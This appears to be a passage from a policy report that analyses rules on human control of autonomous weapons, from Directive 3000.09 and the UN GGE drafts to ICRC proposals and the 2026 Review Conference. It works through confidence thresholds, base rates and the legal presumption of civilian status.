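| Fixed rule tested in advance | Flight termination unit | Position and path; ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit | Safety analysts and regulators; reliability model and component tests | Often not in time | Required equipment reliability of 0.999 |
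| Fixed rule tested in advance | OSIRIS-REx | Touchdown point; backs away from unsafe areas | Mission team; hazard map and error analysis | No, because of the signal delay | Landed within 1 metre of the target |
| Fixed rule that missed a rare case | Cruise car | Side of impact; stays or pulls over | Cruise; few comparable collisions on the road | Yes, once it had stopped | Dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet |
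| Learned controller without a stated threshold | SRT-H | Next surgical step; acts or corrects itself | Researchers; eight pig gallbladders | Yes | Completed all eight |

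## What rules for weapons require of people

Defibrillators, rockets and spacecraft act within limits that people set beforehand. The main rules for autonomous weapon systems also rely on such limits, although people in public debate often assume that a person will approve each strike.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs the American armed forces. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is a draft of elements for a possible international instrument. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes additions to a later version of that draft. The table shows what each text requires of people. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target.

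| Text | Confirmation of each engagement | Supervision | Prior authorisation within limits | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | No requirement, but weapons that engage only operator-selected targets avoid senior review | A condition for some defensive weapons to avoid senior review | Time, area and other constraints | None beyond existing law |
| GGE on LAWS | No requirement | Optional, since a weapon may deactivate itself instead | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit |
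| ICRC | No addition | No addition | Only targets that are military by nature | Weapons that target people |

### Confirmation of each engagement

Directive 3000.09 gives developers a reason to build in a form of human confirmation. Most autonomous weapons need senior review, but semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets or specific target groups, do not. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. One selection can therefore cover a dozen tanks, so this category does not guarantee that a person confirms each engagement.

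The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Their crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the selected targets when it switches on. If a civilian lorry drives into view while the missile is in the air, the missile may hit the lorry instead of the target the operator confirmed.

Some critics of autonomous weapons think that approving a machine's choice is not enough. In *Guidelines for the Human Control of Weapons Systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked five arrangements from strictest to loosest. In the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. In the second, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. In the third, software picks a target for a person to approve. In the fourth, software attacks unless a person vetoes it in a limited time, and in the fifth,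 it attacks without human involvement. Sharkey accepts the second only if the person can deliberate properly about the targets, and he rejects the third because of automation bias. His standard takes a lot of human attention, since a person who needs two minutes to consider each target would need an hour for 30 targets.

Governments have made their firmest commitments to human control in the case of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.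 A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

Requiring a person to confirm a launch is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for most others. If the confidence a machine needs before acting rises with the harm a mistake would do, no amount of testing could establish enough confidence for a nuclear launch. Requests to launch would also be so rare that approval fatigue would hardly matter. But the person still needs some information that does not come from the machine. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He could not have reasoned that way if he had seen only the words "attack detected".

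### Human judgement in the American directive

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary does not define. Because the phrase applies to commanders as well as operators, the judgement can come long before the weapon fires. Suppose a commander concludes that only enemy warships will pass a stretch of coast tonight and sends a weapon there to attack warships. That commander has exercised judgement, even if nobody looks at any particular ship before the weapon hits it.

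This vagueness is useful because a torpedo, an air-defence battery and a swarm of drones leave people very different amounts of time, and a single fixed rule would not suit them all. But it also means that few arrangements clearly violate the requirement. If two officers disagree about whether ten seconds with a camera image is enough, the phrase does not settle the matter. For most autonomous weapons, the officials who review the design have to decide.

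Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it becomes available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the way it selects and engages targets accounts for risks to others, and that developers have planned realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the test results, including how the weapon performs against enemy countermeasures. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials approve a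 kind of weapon and its intended use, rather than each individual use.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

| Weapon and use | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Selects the targets or specific target groups | No |
| Defence of staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, with only objects as targets | Supervises | No |
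| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with only objects as targets | Supervises | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming | No specific role | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Exercises appropriate judgement, as does the commander | Yes, twice |

Supervised defences are probably exempt because their operators have so little time. If 40 missiles arrive within a minute, one operator has 1.5 seconds for each. At that speed, supervision may not prevent the first mistake. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker requirement than preventing every wrong engagement. Allowing these weapons to target only objects protects people only if the weapons classify objects correctly, which the Patriot battery in Kuwait failed to do.

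The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement and undergo testing, but the waiver removes the main occasion for officials outside the programme to check whether the weapon meets those requirements, at a time when its developers are probably in a hurry.

### Testing and acceptable risk

A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially enough to put it outside the original approval. In effect, the rule addresses distribution shift. Under the same rule, an orchard robot approved for apple trees in July would need new approval to work on pear trees or in October. Much depends on what counts as substantial, because fifty software updates could each seem minor but together produce a different weapon.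 The directive partly guards against this by requiring further testing after changes and monitoring for new conditions in the field.

The directive requires testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but it does not set a permissible error rate. It instructs the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its definition of failure describes minimising risk as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive explicitly does not ask for the lowest possible risk, which would mean a weapon that never fired.

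This is the same kind of weighing that sets the orchard robot's threshold, but without published values for the possible outcomes, so an outsider cannot calculate what confidence the weapon needs. If the officials decided that one wrong engagement in 1,000 was acceptable, the rule of three would require about 3,000 independent trials without an error. It would be hard to run that many realistic trials against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, and harder still to keep their results relevant.

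The directive is also easier to change than a law, because the department issued it itself. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress of changes within 30 days, but not to get permission for them. People were still debating the 2023 definitions in July 2026, when Just Security published an argument against overhauling them.

### When a weapon has to stop or ask

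The directive has a rule similar to the orchard robot's deferral rule. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within those constraints.

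Both rules return a decision to a person, but the orchard robot asks because it is unsure whether a tree is diseased, whereas the weapon asks because it cannot stay within its limits. Suppose the farmer has authorised felling in the north field until Friday. Under the directive's clause, the robot would have to stop or ask before felling a tree on Saturday or in the south field. But on Thursday it could fell a tree in the north field that it considered only 60% likely to be diseased, unless the farmer had also set a minimum confidence.

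A commander could set such a minimum as one of the weapon's operational constraints, but the clause does not require one. The reviewers might demand one when they check the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the law of war has its own rule for doubt about whether a target is civilian. But a designer could meet the clause's explicit limits on time and area with a clock and satellite navigation, neither of which shows whether the weapon has identified its target correctly.

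Even these simpler checks depend on estimates. Suppose a weapon's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres. To be 99.9% sure that the weapon has not crossed a boundary, its estimated position must be about 155 metres inside it. This margin is useless if an enemy sends false navigation signals, because the weapon may then report a small position error while it is kilometres outside the permitted area. The directive requires testing weapons against adaptive adversaries, but this addresses only the kinds of deception that testers think of.

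A weapon also needs a working link to ask an operator for input. If the enemy jams the radio, the clause only allows the weapon to terminate the engagement. A circling drone can easily do that by flying home, but a missile two seconds from impact may not be able to, so it has to make its last check earlier, as OSIRIS-REx did before it touched Bennu.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because an air-defence battery that breaks off an engagement may let a missile through. A threshold based on relative harm would balance that danger against the harm of a wrong shot. The clause does not include this comparison, so the commander has to consider the danger of stopping when setting the limits.

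### The UN group's elements

The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the treaty's members asked the group to work out by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary commitments. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly.

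The version of 18 December 2025 contains wording that had the group's provisional consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies even if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

On 4 September 2026, the chair explained that whether the later wording covers a system depends on what the system can do, not what it was designed for, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The wording would therefore cover Anduril's Altius drone if it can engage targets on its own, even when an operator makes the final decision.

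The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified, from a category of targets from which the system picks what to attack. A system that picks from a category still counts as autonomous under the UN description. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction between a particular formation and a type of tank.

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

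- They should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
- They should make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects.
- They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
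- They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or give it a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures describe authorisation given in advance, within limits. They don't require anyone to confirm an engagement or watch it. The wording on deactivation is "and/or", so an underwater weapon beyond radio range could comply by switching itself off after, for example, six hours, even though nobody could prevent a mistake before then.

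### What the limits can and cannot do

Limits on scale restrict the damage even if the weapon's confidence estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the farmer allows the orchard robot to fell at most 20 trees before reporting back. If every diagnosis is wrong, the loss is 20 × 500 = 10,000. If the robot were allowed to fell all 1,000 flagged trees, the loss could reach 500,000. The farmer can calculate both figures without knowing how well calibrated the robot is.

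A limit on the number of engagements also reduces the chance of any mistake. If a weapon is wrong in 2% of engagements and its mistakes are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of at least one mistake in five engagements and an 87% chance in 100. A commander can further reduce the total number of engagements by sending fewer weapons, but dividing the same 100 engagements among 20 weapons with a limit of five each does little to reduce the chance of a mistake. The limit therefore has to cover the whole operation, as the December draft seems to intend.

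Limits on time and area help keep the commander's information valid. A road that held only military traffic at noon may be full of refugees by three o'clock. A weapon authorised for 20 minutes on that road is less likely than one authorised for the whole day to meet conditions that nobody considered.

None of these limits makes a particular engagement more accurate. A weapon allowed to attack five vehicles in one valley before dusk could hit five buses and still comply with the limits on number, place and time. The limit on types of target is supposed to prevent this, but the weapon has to estimate whether an object belongs to a permitted type. The draft does not mention a minimum confidence for that estimate.

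It does prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of armed conflict requires. How closely they have to anticipate those effects is open to interpretation. A commander might know from good test results that a weapon misidentifies two vehicles in 100 in open desert. The commander can then anticipate the average error rate but not which vehicles the weapon will misidentify. In a town where nobody has tested the weapon, the commander doesn't know even the average, so the prohibition much more plausibly applies.

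The restriction on changing mission parameters could affect confidence gates. Some of the statistical methods described earlier adjust the robot's permitted miss rate after every decision. If a commander set that rate as part of the mission, a weapon that raised it on its own would arguably be changing its own orders. Lowering the rate would be safer for bystanders, but the draft does not distinguish between raising and lowering it.

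### What changed in the final report

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The meeting officially ended that day but actually ran into the early hours of the next. The report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, differs from the December draft in several important ways.

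In one passage of the December draft, since deleted, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair explained the deletion on 3 September, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but he thought a softer word could weaken states' existing obligations.

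Other deletions matter more for confidence estimates. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged the group to keep those requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits all four terms, drops references to design, development and ethics, and narrows the scope from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

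Reliability was the term closest to a demand for a tested error rate. A week later, the chair described what remained to a preparatory meeting, in a speech that appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker demand, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable. It still has some value, since it would be hard to meet without test results.

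The measure on mission parameters seems to have disappeared in the last hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on it. At the meeting a week later, France's list of missing elements included limits on a system's power to change its mission parameters, rules on legal reviews for modified systems, and rules on the technical side of testing.

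Delegations disagreed about how much practical guidance remained. Italy welcomed measures that turn human judgement and control into concrete steps, while Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply them. Italy also described people as exercising control "directly or indirectly", so by its description a commander who sets the limits and then leaves can still be in control.

### Proposals to ban some weapons and targets

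Most of the prohibitions in the UN drafts restate existing law. An army may not attack civilians or use indiscriminate weapons, whether a person or a machine selects the targets. The ICRC wants two further rules specifically for autonomous weapons.

One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and those whose target profile represents a person. Its proposed wording resembles the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

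The argument depends partly on what a machine can recognise. A surrendering soldier may look almost the same as one who is fighting, and the difference may be a gesture that lasts a second. If a classifier could distinguish the two as well as a careful soldier can, part of the argument would lose its force, but the concern about who else would get the weapons would remain. The ban would also leave many people unprotected, because an attack on a tank can kill its crew.

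The ICRC's other rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

Suppose a weapon calculates a 95% probability that it has found the right bus, and there is an 80% chance that the bus still carries soldiers. If these are independent, the chance that the weapon is about to hit a lawful target is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. A tank remains a military object whoever is inside, so for a tank the chance would stay at 95%. The commander's information about a tank therefore goes out of date more slowly than information about a bus.

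The December draft contained a similar limit, to "military objects", but it was gone by July. The ICRC's wording would prevent armed forces from attacking a factory or a bridge with autonomous weapons, which may be one reason the limit was dropped.

### What governments want

Nearly every government that spoke at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 supported further work on these weapons under the convention, and many said human control was necessary. The governments disagreed about whether an international instrument should be binding and whether it should specify what human control involves.

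Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law of armed conflict but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages, including reducing harm. Under this approach, two states could both affirm human control even if one required a person to confirm each engagement and the other required only a commander's order that morning.

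The United States praised the group's description of autonomous weapons and its explanation of control and human judgement. Its delegate wanted several more years of work, with subgroups for legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not ask for a binding treaty. The delegate also said that the review of modified systems was an open question, although the American directive already settles it for U.S. forces.

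In its statement on 4 September, Türkiye accepted the elements only on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, and it opposed using them as a step towards a binding instrument. It also denied that references to control and human judgement require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. By its reading, a system may carry out autonomous functions, including navigating and protecting itself, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Türkiye thus explicitly defends prior authorisation within limits, which most governments leave implicit.

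Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Its delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and argued that another round of discussions would not settle the open questions. Switzerland also sought a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and voluntary parts. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate within the convention and warned against moving the issue to another forum. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it would only repeat its discussions.

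Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 70 make up about 55% of the parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations on its own.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

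The parties had to decide the next step at a five-day conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters.

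Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports a compromise that gives government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only allowed the group to formulate elements of an instrument, but falls well short of the binding instrument that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted concluded by the end of 2026.

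Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to an October 2026 resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can adopt such resolutions by majority vote, but a protocol in Geneva requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can still block one in 2028.

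A protocol would also bind only the states that join it. If the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed outside, their own policies would still determine how much a person has to do before a weapon fires. The United States' policy, Directive 3000.09, does not define the "appropriate levels" of judgement it requires and has no published error rate.

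## Whether a weapon may act on its own estimate of doubt

No current or proposed rule for autonomous weapons sets a minimum confidence for identifying a target. The law of war does have a rule for doubtful cases, and it applies to every attacker, whatever the weapon.

### The legal rule on doubt

The rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), an attacker must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

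Neither article gives a number, and it would be hard to choose one. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) write in *Out of the Loop* that doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Such an attacker considers the available information, the safety of friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of a later opportunity. Two soldiers may each be 90% sure that a figure on a roof is a combatant. If the first can wait for daylight and the second's unit is under fire, 90% may be enough for the second to attack but not the first.

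States disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 50 applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after an assessment of the facts, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops (ICRC, *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*). The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) describes two other national positions. Under one state's military manual, people are protected until its forces "are sure" that they are not civilians. Another state would weigh any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

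The United States never joined the treaty, and until 2023 it denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law presumes anyone to be a civilian. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates otherwise. Being a man of military age is not enough to overcome the presumption. Michael Meier, the Army lawyer who wrote the article, says no serious commentator thinks the slightest doubt triggers the presumption.

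Lawyers also disagree about whether the presumption covers doubt about what a person is doing. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, but a soldier who sees a civilian digging beside a road may not be able to tell whether the hole is for a bomb or a drain.

Weighing doubt against the consequences of not attacking works like the orchard robot's threshold. Suppose killing a civilian is a loss of 100 and letting a combatant go is a loss of 10. If p is the probability that the person is a combatant, attacking has the lower expected loss when 100(1 − p) < 10p, which requires about 91% confidence. If the combatant is about to ambush a patrol and letting him go is also a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 50%. An even chance of killing a civilian is hard to reconcile with a rule that presumes people to be civilians. Requiring soldiers to be sure avoids that result,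 but it leaves the patrol exposed in all but the clearest cases.

### A threshold that people set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher, both at the U.S. Naval War College when they wrote their article, suggest that people could set the acceptable level of doubt before a mission. The weapon's software would assign values to sensor data to estimate the probability that a target is a combatant. That probability would fall if the target were small enough to be a child and rise if it launched a missile. The weapon would hold fire if doubt reached the limit, so a 5% limit on doubt is the same as a 95% confidence threshold.

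If a weapon's limit on doubt is fixed, the commander has to decide whether it is reasonable where the weapon will operate. If the limit is adjustable, the commander could change it before launch, or by radio after a report that displaced civilians have entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. When the weapon reaches its limit, it breaks off the attack or prompts an operator for a decision. The limit would supply the minimum confidence missing from the American directive's rule on when a weapon must stop or prompt an operator.

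The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already proposed a related design called an ethical governor, software that checks each planned use of force against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any that would break them. The governor depends on the information it receives, so if the weapon's classifier labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor may not block an attack on it.

In both proposals, people make the legal judgement when they choose the limits and when they send the weapon into a particular place. That judgement can go out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the more time has passed since the last adjustment, because daily life in the target area changes. They also expect software that can measure doubt precisely to be very hard to develop.

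A machine's main advantage in doubtful cases is that it doesn't need to fire to protect itself. If a car drives quickly towards a checkpoint, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a parent taking a sick child to hospital. A machine at the same checkpoint could let the car come close and risk being destroyed. Schmitt and Thurnher, citing Arkin, suggest that weapons could hold fire until someone fires at them, or be sacrificed to reveal a combatant. Britain's reason for tolerating some doubt is the duty to protect troops, which would not apply if no troops were in danger. A machine could therefore follow a stricter threshold than anyone could reasonably demand of a soldier.

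It is less clear that armies would program it that way. Schmitt and Thurnher count a weapon's survivability among the factors that determine which precautions are feasible, so a commander with few expensive drones may not want to lose them. Waiting is also dangerous if the weapon is guarding other people. Return fire also does not prove that somebody is a combatant, because a frightened civilian may shoot at a machine circling the house.

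### When most objects are civilian

The threshold depends on a probability that varies with how common military targets are where the weapon is searching. Suppose a weapon examining vehicles on a road recognises 99% of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of civilian ones (its specificity). If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, the weapon raises an alarm for 99 of them and for 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so half of its alarms are false.

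The same weapon gives very different results on other roads:

| Military share of vehicles | Correct alarms per 10,000 vehicles | False alarms per 10,000 vehicles | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The share of vehicles that are military can change within hours. It may be one in ten during a night curfew and one in 1,000 on a market morning. If a commander approved the weapon at night because 92% of its alarms were correct, that figure would no longer hold in the morning, even though the weapon had not changed.

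A confidence estimate does not remove this problem, because calibration depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. Each vehicle's odds of being military, as the weapon calculates them, then have to be multiplied by the odds on the actual road:

true odds = calculated odds × (military share / civilian share)

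A calculated confidence of 99% that a vehicle is military means odds of 99 to 1. If that calculation assumed that half of all vehicles are military, but only one in 100 on the road is, the correct odds are 99 × 1/99, or even, so the true probability is 50%. Raising the threshold to 99.9% increases this to about 91%. If only one vehicle in 1,000 is military, even 99.9% confidence corresponds to a true probability of 50%.

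Engineers can build this correction into the weapon, but somebody has to enter the share of vehicles that are military. If the commander enters 1 in 10 and the true share is 1 in 100, the weapon will treat a 50% chance that a vehicle is military as a 92% chance. The farmer can find out how common the disease is through laboratory tests on a random sample of trees, but an army usually cannot take a random sample of vehicles behind enemy lines.

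The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, who also make more false identifications when nearly everyone around them is a civilian. But a soldier may notice that a school has just let out and expect buses. A weapon can adjust only if its designers gave it that kind of information or if someone can update it.

A second look can help if it provides new evidence. On the road where one vehicle in 100 is military, a second alarm from an equally accurate sensor with independent errors raises the probability that the vehicle is military from 50% to 99%. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability rises only to about 66%. Waiting is much less useful if the weapon only takes more pictures of the same truck from the same angle.

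To make 99% of alarms correct on that road with a single look, engineers would have to reduce false alarms from one civilian vehicle in 100 to about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, they would need to test about 30,000 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm to show this. It would be far easier to send the weapon somewhere with fewer civilians. In the table, raising the military share of vehicles from one in 100 to half increases the share of correct alarms as much as cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold.

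### Enemies who deceive the sensors

In war, the people a weapon targets want it to make mistakes. The ICRC's position paper of December 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures, and concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, when such interference is less common.

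An error rate measured in testing may not hold when an enemy is trying to deceive the classifier. Suppose that in ordinary traffic a classifier mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a missile launcher, because of a rare combination of cargo, shadow and viewing angle. An enemy who discovers the combination can reproduce it on every truck, to waste the attacker's missiles or to provoke a strike that kills civilians and discredits the attacker. The statistical guarantees described earlier don't cover this, because they hold only if new cases come from the same source as the test cases, and the enemy deliberately chooses cases that differ.

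Combatants can also disguise themselves as civilians. The law of war forbids them to do so in order to attack, but some do it anyway. If an enemy learns that a weapon holds fire near anyone the size of a child, its fighters have a reason to move with children. The old American manual similarly argued against presuming civilian status at all, because fighters might exploit the presumption and so endanger civilians. A secret threshold of doubt would be harder to exploit, but outsiders could not check whether it was reasonable. If the enemy did exploit the threshold, the attacker would be tempted to tolerate more doubt, which would put nearby civilians at greater risk.

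### The Red Cross position and its critics

The ICRC accepts that machines can perform some technical tasks but argues that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. In its view, each engagement is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore establish at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Since the person does not know which object will trigger a strike, or when, this is possible only under strict limits.

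The ICRC's claim about doubt directly opposes the idea of a preset threshold. It describes decisions about civilian status as qualitative assessments that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". In its example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Although a camera could record the same movements in either case, the thief keeps his protection if he wants to sell the weapons for personal gain and loses it during the act if he wants to help the other side.

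Recognising surrender raises a similar problem, and is one reason the ICRC has proposed a ban on weapons that target people. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as a surrender and others only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which might break the rule against denying quarter.

These examples support two claims. The first is that sensors and software cannot yet interpret such scenes reliably, which better technology could change. The second is that no number could ever represent the judgement. The thief's case supports the second claim less than it first appears to, because a soldier watching from a distance cannot see the thief's motive either. The soldier may be able to learn it in other ways, such as shouting a warning or asking a local person, but a machine could in principle use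 some of these too.

The ICRC also doubts that probabilities can substitute for understanding. Engineers could predict the behaviour of a complex swarm only as a distribution of outcomes. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate a swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that swarms relying on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This conclusion seems too sweeping, because commanders also rely on distributions when they fire artillery, whose shells scatter around the aiming point. The objection is stronger if nobody has tested the swarm in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, because the distribution is then a guess.

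Besides the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, the paper recommends restricting other autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects and requiring effective supervision, with time to intervene. Where supervision is impossible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself. Keeping weapons away from civilians also addresses the base-rate problem, because it removes most of the objects that could cause false alarms. Many weapons already meet most of these conditions. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons, except mines, and can intervene.

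Some writers think this approach asks too much of machines. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law holds both people and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. *Beyond the Ban* divides the debate into "techno-pessimists", who expect machines never to comply with the law, and "techno-optimists", who expect them to comply and perhaps to make war less violent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule on distinguishing civilians from military targets, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. It also finds the critics' definition of these weapons too broad. The ICRC's definition does cover a wide range, from landmines to the guns that defend ships against missiles.

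The disagreement partly depends on what would happen without the weapon. Suppose soldiers in a town wrongly attack civilians in 3% of engagements and a machine does so in 1%. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a ban could then increase the danger to civilians, because the attacker could lawfully use the less accurate method. The ICRC also compares alternatives, but notes that the rules on precautions may require a different weapon if that weapon would let a person cancel the strike or give a warning. Laboratory accuracy figures cannot settle the disagreement because they leave out deception and the changing mix of targets.

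### Objections that better estimates cannot answer

Better sensors and calibration would reduce mistaken identifications and might eventually solve much of the problem of recognising surrender. Other objections would remain even if all the weapon's probability estimates were accurate.

The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Software can estimate the harm from the size of the blast, the strength of nearby buildings and the likely number of people inside. But somebody also has to judge how much harm the advantage justifies. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming a maximum level of harm in advance. They think it would generally be reasonable in an intense conflict to set this maximum at one civilian for an attack on an enemy tank.

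Suppose one strike on a tank has an 80% chance of killing one civilian, and another has a 10% chance of killing eight. Both would kill 0.8 civilians on average, so a weapon that compares the average with a limit of one would carry out either. A commander might accept the first and refuse the second. Even with more accurate estimates, the commander would still have to decide whether to limit the average or the worst case, and whether one civilian death is the right limit for destroying a tank.

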